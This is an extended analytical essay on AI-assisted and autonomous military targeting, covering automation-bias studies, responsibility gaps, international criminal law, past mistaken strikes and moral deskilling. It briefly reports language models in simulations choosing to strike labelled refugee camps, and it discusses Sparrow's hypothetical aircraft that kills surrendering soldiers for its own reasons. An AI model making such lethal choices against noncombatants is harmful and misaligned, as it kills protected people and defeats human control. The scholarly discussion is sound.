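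Even the untrained public resisted wrong advice about aircraft more often than Holbrook's participants resisted the robot. The people and tasks differed, so we shouldn't read too much into the gap, but one plausible reason is that the aircraft was still on the screen, while the symbol in the drone experiment had disappeared. An analyst looking at a box around a tractor can also check the advice against the image, but an operator with only a name and a score has nothing to check it against, which makes him closer to Holbrook's participants.

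### Advice about right and wrong

A machine can also influence what people think they ought to do. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months on simulated command tasks with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. Their five options ranged from saving every civilian but losing six million soldiers to saving every soldier but losing four million civilians.

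After each cadet had chosen, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. About half the cadets moved towards that option (20 of the 41 with a robot adviser and ten of the 21 with a human one). The adviser then recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths. Of the 30 cadets who had moved, 28 moved again, and 16 ended up exactly where they had started.

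Several cadets said they didn't trust the robot on moral questions. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Yet as a group, cadets with a robot adviser changed their choices about as much as those with a human one. Few said they were simply following advice, and they usually gave a moral reason for their new choice, such as the lower number of deaths. A commander who asked why they had changed their minds might therefore not have learned how much the adviser influenced them.

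A dissertation by Wolff also found that people gave AI and human advice similar weight in moral dilemmas. But in one of its studies, advice to follow moral rules reliably changed people's choices, while advice to pursue the best overall outcome had little effect. This difference makes it harder to know how easily a machine's advice could persuade soldiers to sacrifice civilians. The study by Tossell and colleagues had no group that reconsidered the dilemma without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway, or because they guessed that the researchers expected them to.

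### Who feels responsible?

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions for each emergency, but an AI disabled those it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The drone crashed in the last emergency whatever they chose, and they then rated how responsible they felt.

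People with a single available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. The single-action group also made the best decisions in the first nine rounds, because the AI always left the correct action available.

When participants had only one available action, rejecting it couldn't save the drone, and they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. They were arguably right to feel less responsible, since they had almost no control over what happened. The choice of an operator who approves or rejects one proposed target looks similar, but he can prevent a death by rejecting it. If he feels no more responsible than the participants did, he is underestimating what he can do, unless his commanders have made rejection impossible in practice.

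Salatino and colleagues studied the same question with a military task. According to the preprint, cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack, based on the presence of enemies and the risk of harming others. The researchers varied how the AI behaved. The published version, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), reports that the cadets said they felt less responsible when they worked with either of two AIs.

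The team also measured the cadets' sense of agency, which *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* defines as the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. Researchers can measure this implicitly, for example from how much time people think passed between pressing a button and seeing the result. Measured implicitly, the cadets' sense of agency was stronger in the morally difficult situations. A cadet could therefore experience the attack as his own action and still say he was not very responsible for it.

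Feeling less responsible may change what people are willing to do. *Rethinking personhood and agency* summarises psychological research in which people often tolerated harm more readily when they saw it as someone else's doing. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants divided money between themselves and another person, and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved the AI gave away significantly less. Participants who normally cared more about others were more likely to involve it, so the difference doesn't seem to arise because selfish people chose the AI. Keeping some money is very different from killing someone, but the experiment suggests that a conscientious person may find a machine especially useful for avoiding a decision that troubles him.

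### What other people think

Other people may blame an operator for striking a wrong target even if he feels that he only did what the software recommended. Tossell and colleagues summarise earlier research in which observers blamed humans more than robots for harmful actions, but blamed robots more for harmful inaction. The difference shrank when the robot seemed more human. If people judge real strikes in the same way, an operator who approves a wrong target may get more blame than a machine that strikes the same target by itself.

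Faas and colleagues warn that a supervisor with no real choice can become a scapegoat. Their study doesn't show how often this happens, because they asked the supervisors to judge themselves, the AI and its developer, but didn't ask outsiders to judge the supervisors. Studies like theirs can show whether an operator has stopped seeing a decision as his own, but not whether he deserves to be punished for it.

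### What makes people less deferential?

People who know more about AI seem better at recognising when its advice is right, though the evidence is limited. Among Horowitz and Kahn's participants who had done badly during practice, those with little background in AI were right only about half the time when they switched answers, compared with nearly 70% of the time for those with the most background.

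A second recommendation can also undo the effect of the first, as it did for most of the cadets who had moved towards sacrificing civilians. But both recommendations came from the same adviser, so some cadets may just have deferred to it twice. A better test would use a separate adviser who had seen different evidence and didn't know what the first had said.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI, although the task was planning healthy meals. Most of the experiments on wrong advice already included the first measure, since participants had to commit to an answer before they received any advice. Operators in a war often see the machine's recommendation first and may never form an independent view, so the experiments could understate how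 much operators defer.

Real war might also make people more careful than they are in a simulation. None of the participants could kill anyone, and most were civilians or students. Only Tossell's cadets had months of practice with the system advising them, and that was on other tasks. A trained officer who knows that a family may die could examine the evidence much more closely. Or he could be exhausted and frightened, as the Vincennes crew were, and make worse use of it than a student in a quiet room. We can't tell from these experiments which effect is stronger.

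They also don't include a commander who wants more targets. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures require soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from the people who wrote the procedures, not from the operator's automation bias. If B. approved names because his superiors had told him to accept the list, a course on the limits of AI might have taught him to doubt it, but it wouldn't have given him permission or time to act on his doubts.

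## Who is responsible when the wrong person is killed?

Suppose B. approved a name on Lavender's list, and the army then killed a teenager whose uncle, a militant, had given him an old phone. The boy's mother could reasonably ask who was responsible. B. approved the strike, his superiors told him to accept the list, and engineers built the program that flagged the phone. Each could blame the others. If a weapon had selected the boy autonomously, nobody in B.'s position would have approved the strike.

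A responsibility gap exists when someone suffers a wrong through a machine and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in a 2004 article about machines that learn. These machines adapt to what they encounter, so neither their makers nor their users can fully predict what they will do. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) quotes Matthias's conclusion that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them.

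### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned this idea into an argument against autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not mistaken them for fighters. It knows they want to surrender and kills them for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes trial. Sparrow's argument about whom to try instead runs roughly as follows:

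1. A just war requires that someone can fairly answer for the people killed in it. Otherwise an army treats its enemies like vermin, and their families can't find out who was responsible or why they died.
2. The programmers can't answer for this attack unless they were negligent. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets. And if it learns from experience, it will make choices that they neither predicted nor controlled, much as grown-up children do things their parents never taught them.
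3. The commander can't answer for it either. The more a weapon really chooses its own targets, the less its orders determine what it does, and at some point we would be punishing an officer for decisions he did not control.
4. The machine can't answer for it, because punishment requires something that can suffer. If a machine could suffer in a way that deserved our sympathy, we would have to care about its death as we do about a soldier's, and there would be little point in sending it instead of one.
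5. Nobody else is left, so an army that uses such weapons can't meet the requirement for a just war.
6. It is therefore wrong to use them.

Sparrow objects to a way of fighting that typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes, though he accepts that accidents happen in all wars and doesn't demand a culprit for every death. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too immature to be held responsible for what they do. He expects machines to remain in the same position for the foreseeable future.

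Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than its conclusion might suggest. He accepts that if a weapon is merely unpredictable, the officer who uses it is responsible, as he would be for a stray artillery shell. In August 2026 the New York Times reported that an AI-guided Russian drone had killed three Ukrainian civilians. The drone was designed to recognise propane tanks, and someone had launched it towards a filling station. In the Jacobin interview *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow doubted that the drone was fully autonomous, because people had chosen both the kind of target and the place. It may still fit the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, but by Sparrow's reasoning the people who launched it can be held responsible for the deaths.

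The Harpy doesn't have its own reasons for killing anyone either. But Sparrow's aircraft is less far-fetched than it was in 2007, because language models in Drinkall's simulations sometimes chose to strike correctly labelled refugee camps.

### Does every death need someone to blame?

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think Sparrow starts from the wrong requirement. They give the example of a bridge, which an engineer has to make strong enough, an inspector has to check, and drivers have to use within its weight limit. If the bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. If it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton lorry over it when the limit was five tons, the driver is to blame. But if it collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, there may be nobody to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge was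 better spent elsewhere.

Simpson and Müller use the term "tolerance level" for how reliable a system must be. For an autonomous weapon, the tolerance level might allow it to attack one noncombatant for every 100 combatants. Public authorities would have to set that level and test the weapon, engineers would have to build the weapon to meet the level, and commanders would have to use it only in the conditions it was tested for. Anyone who failed to do so would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone did their part, a few noncombatants would still die, but nobody would be to blame.

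Whether an army may impose that risk on people who never agreed to it depends on how the risk falls. Simpson and Müller adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a small risk of death:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
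| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but only by making a million people five times more likely to die than if the government had done nothing. Policy G also treats people unequally, but it leaves everyone safer. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can resemble G by removing the risk to the soldiers they replace and exposing enemy civilians to less risk than a human army would. They therefore require that the risk to enemy noncombatants be lower than with an all-human force and as low as the technology allows.

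The first condition is hard to meet. The relevant risk to a civilian is the risk over the whole war, which can rise even as each strike becomes more accurate, if the army carries out many more strikes. Even if the average risk falls, it can rise for some groups, such as reporters whom the software mistakes for couriers. That would be policy F, which Simpson and Müller's reasoning would rule out because nobody could justify it to the reporters.

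Sparrow could reply that his aircraft didn't fail the way a bridge does, because it decided to kill the prisoners. Simpson and Müller answer this with Sparrow's own comparison to child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and made them fight, and Simpson and Müller hold Kony and his lieutenants responsible for the people those children killed. Kony wanted unjust killings, but they think someone with better aims would be responsible too. A person who lets a learner drive alone is negligent and is responsible for the crash. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for Sparrow, who wrote that nobody is responsible when child armies kill civilians.

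### What a commander controls

Himmelreich accepts, for the sake of argument, that responsibility requires control, but he thinks commanders have more control than Sparrow allows. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that:

- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

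Suppose she sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. She controls whether people in the region face the risk that it will bomb something, even though she doesn't control whether it bombs a particular truck, because it might have found a different truck or nothing at all. Himmelreich compares this case to that of a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer isn't excused by his lack of control over which victim dies.

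Unlike the killer, who wants someone dead, the commander would be horrified if her drone killed prisoners. Himmelreich's other example is closer to the commander's position. The head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is dangerous, and the climber and a ranger die. The team's head has to explain her decision and perhaps apologise, even if she deserves no blame. Whether she deserves blame depends on what she knew and how carefully she decided.

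Sparrow had already considered the comparison with artillery and objected that it treats a weapon that chooses its targets as if it were merely inaccurate. But Himmelreich can accept that the weapon chooses its targets, because a commander can be responsible for releasing something that makes its own choices.

A better objection is that holding commanders responsible for the risk they took ignores the outcome. Suppose two commanders send identical drones on identical patrols, and one drone returns without firing while the other kills 40 prisoners. Both commanders took the same risk, so on Himmelreich's account they are equally responsible. The prisoners' families may find this inadequate. The same problem arises without machines, as when two people drive home equally drunk and only one hits a child. Philosophers disagree about whether that driver is more to blame, but they don't conclude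 that neither driver is responsible.

A commander also has to be able to foresee the risk. Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (chapter published May 2026) that commanders may not use a system unless they can reliably understand how it will behave where they mean to use it. This closes much of Sparrow's gap. If tests showed that the weapon sometimes attacks prisoners, a commander who launches it accepts that risk. If nobody tested how it treats prisoners, she is careless to launch it among soldiers who may surrender. That leaves cases in which a well-tested weapon fails in a way nobody had reason to expect. Like the 300-year flood, these deaths may be nobody's fault, and the army would have to say so.

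Other philosophers look beyond the commander. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke (2013) argues that a military hierarchy already distributes responsibility between levels and limits what each level may do, so the weapon's creators and its civilian and military superiors can be held responsible for its actions. Wood (2024), replying to an article by Isaac Taylor on collective responsibility, argues that in almost every case some human will obviously be responsible for the decision to deploy the weapon.

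An army can also be responsible as an institution. It can investigate a death, apologise, pay compensation and change its procedures even if no single officer knew enough to prevent the death. This is useful when 50 people each made a small, reasonable decision and those decisions together led to the death. But it also suits careless officers, who lose nothing personally when the army takes the blame for them.

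### Intent and knowledge

Convicting someone of a crime is much harder than showing that he ought to answer for a death. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes intentionally directing attacks against civilians a war crime. Under Article 30, a conviction normally requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have read this awareness test as requiring near certainty. Recklessness, or going ahead despite knowing about a serious risk, is therefore not normally enough.

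Other courts have gone further. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

An operator who believes that the man in the house is a fighter doesn't intend to attack a civilian, even if he formed that belief carelessly. The software may help his defence, because he can point out that it gave the man a score of 90%.

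Now suppose a commander orders strikes on a whole list of 100 names, knowing that each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that the list contains no errors is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so he can be practically certain that his order will kill people who aren't fighters. But he can reply that he didn't aim at any of them and would have removed the wrong names if he had known which they were. It is far from clear that a court would combine a hundred separate risks to find that he intended to attack civilians.

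The UN mission thought the American failure at Minab was worse than negligence, but international convictions are hardest to get in cases between carelessness and intent, and the United States has never joined the ICC. National law can cover more conduct. American military prosecutors can charge soldiers with dereliction of duty or negligent homicide, neither of which requires intent to attack civilians.

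### Why a weapon isn't a subordinate

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a commander criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and didn't take the necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Some lawyers have suggested treating an autonomous weapon as one of those forces, which would seem to make careless commanders responsible for what it does. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) gives several reasons why this doesn't work.

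Command responsibility concerns a relationship between people. In the trial of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whom appeals judges later acquitted, the ICC listed signs that a commander has effective control, including the power to promote and discipline subordinates and to start investigations. A commander can't promote or discipline a drone. He can withdraw it from the battlefield or limit where it operates, but he can do the same with a cannon. He also can't fulfil his duty to punish, because handing a drone over to prosecutors would serve no purpose.

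The commander's guilt also depends on a crime by a subordinate. A machine can't form the intention that makes an attack on civilians a war crime, and a human operator who honestly believed the target was lawful may have lacked it too. Buchan and Tsagourias, two lawyers whom Spadaro discusses, argue that the weapon's attack on civilians is enough to meet this requirement. They point out that a superior can remain responsible when a subordinate has an excuse such as diminished mental capacity. Spadaro replies that such excuses are exceptional, whereas no machine can have the required state of mind.

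A commander who should have known that his targeting list was unreliable could escape liability under Article 28 because the operator trusted it in good faith. If an operator deliberately sent a weapon against a crowded market, a commander who should have stopped him could be convicted.

Jenks and Roff argue in *AI Enabled Weapons* (2022) that the theory of command responsibility will need to shift. Spadaro quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who warns that it would be unjust to convict commanders for the actions of a weapon they "can neither predict nor punish". A new offence of recklessly deploying a weapon would avoid this problem because the court would judge the decision to launch, which the commander controlled, and wouldn't have to treat the weapon as a soldier.

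### Kunduz and Kabul

Even when people make every decision, few face punishment for a mistaken strike. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The medical charity had given the US military the hospital's coordinates.

According to the military's own investigation, the crew were looking for a nearby building that the Taliban had seized. They had taken off in a hurry without the list of protected sites. When their equipment directed them to an empty field, they chose a large building that seemed to fit the description. Just before firing, they sent its coordinates to their headquarters, where staff had the list but didn't notice the match.

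Sixteen service members received administrative punishments, such as reprimands or removal from command, and none faced criminal charges. The military acknowledged that some of them had broken the law of armed conflict but said this wasn't a war crime, because nobody had intended to attack a hospital.

On 29 August 2021, three days after a deadly bombing at Kabul airport, American drone operators followed a white Toyota around the city for about eight hours because they believed the driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine members of his family, including seven children. The Pentagon at first defended the strike, then admitted it was a mistake. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, among other errors, but found no violation of the law, and nobody was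 punished.

There is no public evidence that an algorithm chose the target in Kunduz or Kabul. The people who left without the list and the people who missed the matching coordinates were identifiable, and their superiors could have chosen to treat them more severely. A supporter of autonomous weapons could cite these cases to argue that such weapons would leave no less accountability than armies already accept, but this wouldn't answer Sparrow, who is worried about deaths for which even a strict and honest army could find nobody to punish. A software error would also give an army that is already reluctant to punish its own people another reason not to.

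### What the state owes

A state can be responsible under international law even if no individual is guilty of a crime. The Hague Convention of 1907, which binds the United States, requires a side that violates the laws of war to pay compensation "if the case demands", and makes it responsible for everything members of its armed forces do. Additional Protocol I contains the same rule. Members of the armed forces launch autonomous weapons, so a state can't escape responsibility by saying that the weapon chose the target.

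But the state owes compensation only if it broke the law, and an honest mistake made despite proper care doesn't break it. Families can rarely make a foreign state pay, because national courts seldom hear claims against other states over their armies' conduct in war. Families usually depend instead on voluntary payments that admit no legal liability. After Kunduz, the United States paid about $6,000 for each person killed. At that rate, 1,000 wrongful deaths would cost $6 million, about the price of a few cruise missiles, so the payments give an army little financial reason to be careful.

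Simpson and Müller compare autonomous weapons to a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in a few patients. The manufacturer may be right to sell the drug because it protects many more people, but may still owe compensation to the patients it harms. A treaty could likewise require a state to pay for every noncombatant its autonomous weapons kill, whether or not anyone was at fault. Simpson and Müller note that a strict legal standard might do much to reduce unjust deaths because of the incentive it creates, though the payments would have to be far higher than those after Kunduz. Families would still need an investigation to learn why their relatives died.

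### The operator as a crumple zone

With a targeting support system, someone can always formally be held responsible, because a person approved the target. Sparrow doubted in 2007 that this was enough. He gave the example of a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked as friend or enemy. If an icon is wrong and the pilot shoots down a friendly aircraft, it isn't obvious that the pilot should take the blame.

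The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone. The crumple zone of a car collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to the accident takes the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. B. could easily have been in one. He approved each strike, but other people had determined how good the list was and how many targets they expected from him. Some of the supervisors Faas and colleagues studied felt less responsible, but that feeling wouldn't protect an operator from an inquiry.

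Filler, whose chapter comes from a US defence institute, describes the same problem from the top of the hierarchy. Operators carry the liability for decisions they have no practical way to stop, while senior leaders say they lacked the knowledge or control to prevent the harm. He calls this a "moral car wash", in which confidence scores and validation checks let leaders feel that a procedure authorised the killing and that the act isn't really their own. He thinks institutions create any accountability gap through what they choose or neglect to do, and that the technology doesn't make one inevitable. He points out that a US Navy captain still loses her command if negligence causes her ship to collide with another while she is asleep.

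Sparrow would worry that this rule punishes people for things they couldn't control. But removing a captain from command is much less severe than sending her to prison, so a navy can reasonably require less proof of personal fault.

A common proposal for preventing gaps in responsibility is to make software keep a detailed log. Filler argues that this confuses traceability with accountability. A system is traceable if investigators can reconstruct how it reached a result, including which data it used and who approved the output. Accountability requires a person who must answer for the consequences. Filler doesn't dismiss logs, which may be far more reliable than a frightened soldier's memory in showing what information people considered. But someone with authority still has to use the log as evidence.

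A log can also lead people to blame the wrong person. Suppose it shows that an operator opened a file at 02:14:07 and approved the strike at 02:14:27. That is clear evidence that he spent 20 seconds on the decision, but it doesn't show that his commander had demanded 200 decisions before the end of the shift, unless someone preserved that order too. At Minab, analysts had recorded the alterations to the site in 2019, and nobody has yet publicly answered for the failure to use that record.

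### One strike and four people

Suppose the man in the two-storey house is a bus driver whose cousin, a fighter, gave him a phone two months ago. The software still connects the phone with the armed group, so it gives the driver a high score and proposes his house as a target. An operator approves it, and a missile kills the driver, his wife and their two children.

| | What they knew | What they could have done | What they owe |
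|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | The model can't tell when a phone changes hands, as the manual clearly states | Make the software flag phones whose pattern of use suddenly changes | An honest account of the tests, and a correction |
| Data analyst | Many phones in the district have changed hands since the bombing began | Mark the affected names as well as reporting the problem | An explanation of why the names stayed on the list |
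| Commander | Both the manual's warning and the analyst's report | Order new checks, allow more time per name, or suspend strikes based on phone records | A full explanation to investigators and the family, and probably the loss of his command |
| Operator | A name, a score and a picture of the roof | Reject the target or ask for more time | A truthful account of what he checked and what he was told |

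The commander deserves most of the blame, because he knew about this weakness and had the authority to deal with it. He can't reduce his share by showing that the analyst was careless too, because two people can both be fully to blame for a death that either could have prevented.

An international court would probably convict none of them. Nobody meant to attack a civilian. Since the operator made an honest mistake, there may be no underlying crime for which the commander could be responsible under Article 28. A national court could still try the commander for dereliction of duty. The state should pay compensation, because its forces didn't do everything feasible to verify the target.

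Small changes to the story would change these judgements. If the operator had read the analyst's report and had an hour to look into the target, he would deserve serious blame for approving the target, and the software's recommendation would be a poor excuse. If the cousin had handed over the phone that same afternoon, just after a careful check, perhaps nobody would be to blame. The state would then owe the family nothing under current law, though it would have to pay under a rule that didn't require fault.

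The commander could also have sent an autonomous drone to follow the phone and strike whoever was carrying it. His responsibility would hardly change, because he would have known the same facts and ignored the same warnings. He would have no operator to blame or to notice the children's bicycles outside the house.

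## Does relying on AI weaken soldiers' moral skill or spare them moral injury?

An operator who sees children's bicycles outside a house will doubt the target only if he has learned that such details matter. Operators learn this partly by making difficult decisions themselves. If software makes those decisions for them, they may get too little practice to notice when it is wrong. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this loss of moral judgement through lack of practice "moral deskilling". Some supporters of military AI see a benefit in the same change, because soldiers who no longer decide to kill may not have to live with having made that decision.

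### Vallor's argument

Sociologists used "deskilling" to describe what happened to factory machinists when automated tools made their skills less valuable. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, applied the term to ethics. She starts from Aristotle, who thought people acquire virtues much as they acquire skills, by repeated practice. A child becomes honest by telling the truth, at first by copying honest people. An honest adult has also learned whom to tell, when, and how much. Moral skill isn't enough for virtue, since someone who has it may still lie, but a person without it will often do wrong despite good intentions.

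Israeli officers who manually prepared strikes on private homes practised moral judgement, because they might find a reason to stop at any step. An officer using Lavender at B.'s pace could approve 1,800 names in a ten-hour shift and practise little beyond telling men from women.

Vallor expected the operator's task to shrink even where people keep a veto. Operators may have a fraction of a second to use it and may have to supervise dozens or hundreds of machines at once. Her concern extends beyond autonomous weapons to programs such as an algorithm from West Point that ranks the most valuable targets in a terrorist network. She asks what moral qualities officers would still need if they relied on such programs.

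Her best point is that the first people to supervise the software can draw on their years of working without it, but their successors won't have had those years. To be fit to overrule a decision, a person must have become good at making the same or similar decisions, which requires learning from mistakes and being corrected by people who are already good at it.

Vallor thinks the loss of moral skill would matter even if machines made better decisions than soldiers. She compares it to the loss of handicraft, since we would be sorry if nobody could make beautiful things any more, even if machines could make them just as well. This argument is less persuasive, because if an autonomous weapon really spared thousands of civilians, an army could hardly refuse to use it just to keep its officers in practice. Vallor accepts that a fall in civilian deaths would have to count in any moral assessment.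 She thinks the best option may be to automate only the decisions that people consistently get badly wrong and leave the rest to soldiers. AI could also help soldiers improve, for example by pointing out morally important details or giving feedback on their decisions.

### Is war a good place to learn restraint?

In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) objects that Vallor treats military virtue as something people can acquire only in war. Both discuss Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot in Vietnam. On 16 March 1968, US soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in the My Lai massacre. When Thompson realised what was happening, he landed his helicopter between the advancing soldiers and the fleeing villagers.

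For Vallor, Thompson is a model of military virtue. Hovd points out that before the war Thompson had been a boy scout and active in the Episcopal church, and that his family in Georgia condemned the racism around them. If soldiers' moral judgement grows out of ordinary moral judgement, someone who supervises weapons from a distance can have it too. It's hard to see how civilians could be fit to oversee an army if that judgement came only from fighting. Hovd adds that the average soldier sees too little combat to form moral habits from it alone.

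But Thompson could see without much practice that shooting unarmed villagers was wrong, though he needed courage to stop it. An operator with a list of phone records may know that he mustn't kill civilians and still struggle to work out whether a particular man is one. A good upbringing won't teach him that phones change hands when families flee, but he could learn it from an instructor or from the files of past strikes that went wrong. Vallor doubts that simulations can carry the moral weight of real decisions, and she may be right, but people don't need to be near a battlefield to practise finding the mistake in a file.

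*Virtues and Rules in War* also argues that fighting from a distance disrupts the traditional military virtues less than critics suggest, and cites the conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine. A pilot who steers by camera still watches his target and decides whether to hit it, so this example is better evidence about distance than about handing the decision to software.

War can also teach bad habits. The American troops whose contempt for noncombatants Arkin cited had served on the ground in Iraq. Vallor herself quotes Augustine on the cruelty and love of domination that war brings out. The number of decisions a soldier makes about using force probably matters less than whether anyone shows him how to make them well and tells him when he gets one wrong.

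Hovd thinks deskilling is more likely to come from a change in the institution than from a change in the operator's character. He compares this to basketball, where the American professional league widened the area near the basket in 1951 to curb its tallest stars. A player could be as skilled as before but less effective under the new rules. Similarly, an officer may keep all his moral habits and find that they no longer fit what his army does.

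Hovd's example is the American drone campaign against al-Qaeda and the Taliban. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that nothing about drones made them unlawful and that the United States had used airstrikes against enemy leaders since the Second World War. Hovd replies that this leaves out the scale of the campaign. Drones made strikes so cheap that whole communities had to live under circling armed aircraft, and nobody supervising a single strike could weigh the effect on those communities. Autonomous weapons could greatly increase the scale, because an army could buy more of them without training more operators. Hovd therefore expects deskilling mainly among military leaders, who are responsible for the campaign as a whole.

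He is right that someone has to judge the campaign, especially since the law applies to each attack separately. But "deskilling" may be the wrong word. A general who has never had to judge a campaign of 1,000 strikes a day can't have lost the ability to do it. He needs to learn a new skill, and an ethics course for his operators won't teach it to him.

### An unused skill or a lost one

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026), Güneysu argues that moral deskilling is a real threat and sees early signs of it in Gaza. The paper cites officers who rubber-stamped the targets Lavender selected, soldiers who ridiculed the dead, and the filmed demolition of a building as a birthday present for a soldier's two-year-old daughter.

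This is weak evidence of deskilling. Nothing suggests that a targeting program led anyone to film the demolition. Anger after the October attack, loose orders and contempt for Palestinians are more likely explanations, and Güneysu accepts that further research is needed to establish how much of the dehumanisation came from AI. The officers' behaviour is more relevant, but by their account the army stopped requiring them to check Lavender's names about two weeks into the war, which is too soon for them to have forgotten how to examine evidence. B. could still explain which mistake his 20-second check would miss, so he seems to have had a skill he wasn't using.

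Güneysu also discusses Vallor's critics. Nigel Biggar expects soldiers who work with AI to become "differently skilled", and Guha and Galliott call her prediction speculative. Güneysu answers that researchers have documented deskilling in other professions, such as nursing, where new technology broke the work into simpler tasks. But Vallor noted that computers have also freed many people from filing and copying to do more demanding work. She wrote that whether a technology deskills its users is an empirical question and depends on how they use it.

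Vallor, Hovd and Güneysu argue from philosophy, history and other professions, and none of them tested soldiers. For a good test, an army could randomly assign new targeting officers to prepare targets by hand or to approve targets that software proposes. After two years, both groups would examine the same old files without software. Some files would contain a mistake that investigators later found, such as a phone that had changed hands.

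If the officers who had used the software missed more of the mistakes, they would be worse at analysing evidence. If they found the mistakes but no longer saw them as a reason to stop the strike, that would be moral deskilling in a stricter sense. A third group could write down their own judgement before using the software, to test whether this prevents the loss of skill. The army should also test experienced officers before and after they start using the software. Crowston and Bolici, whose work on AI and deskilling Güneysu cites, expect existing skills to erode and newcomers to train to a lower standard. An experiment on recruits alone could detect only the second effect.

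Surveying officers and cadets about fighting alongside AI would be quicker. It could show which weapons they would accept, and whether a human veto or a lower error rate would change their minds, but not how they would act. In the study by Tossell and colleagues, the distrust some cadets expressed poorly predicted how much the robot influenced the group. Officers may also not know that they have become worse at spotting bad targets.

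### Killing without anger

Soldiers can also keep their moral skill and stop applying it. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), argue that armies erode restraint when they turn killing into a dispassionate routine, and that autonomous weapons do this by their nature. They rely on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who asked in the 1970s how people who are not obviously evil come to take part in massacres. He described three processes:

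- **Authorisation.** People in authority order or approve the violence, and those who carry it out stop feeling that they have to judge it for themselves.
- **Routinisation.** The work becomes a series of small, repeated tasks. This leaves fewer moments at which a moral question might come up, and people concentrate on the details.
- **Dehumanisation.** The killers no longer see their victims as individual human beings, so the usual moral rules seem not to apply to them.

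Renic and Schwarz think software can take the role of the authority, because operators who don't fully understand how it works tend to assume it is more likely to be right than they are. Software also turns people into data. An American intelligence source said that analysts in the drone programme stopped using a target's name and called him a "selector". Barack Obama later said the programme had begun to create "the illusion that it is not war", and that he had needed to impose reforms.

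Their other examples include Vietnam, where the US defence secretary Robert McNamara tried to manage the war through statistics. The military measured progress by the number of enemy dead, which gave soldiers a reason to count almost any Vietnamese person as an enemy. Renic and Schwarz also discuss the Nazi camps, though they reject any moral equivalence between genocide and autonomous weapons. They claim that the same processes can operate in much milder forms.

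They accept that rage, fear and hatred cause many atrocities. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller puts much more weight on this. Heller (2023) argued that critics of autonomous weapons imagine a soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and never gives in to fear or anger, and that no such soldier exists. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, replied that he portrayed soldiers as irredeemably flawed.

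Heller (2025) replied in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that they had offered no evidence that training can remove these flaws. No exercise can make soldiers realistically afraid of dying, so no army can fully prepare them for what fear will do to their judgement. He would allow an autonomous weapon only in situations where it complies with the law at least as well as soldiers do, and he wants the state that uses it to prove this. If it then kills fewer civilians, he sees no moral argument against it.

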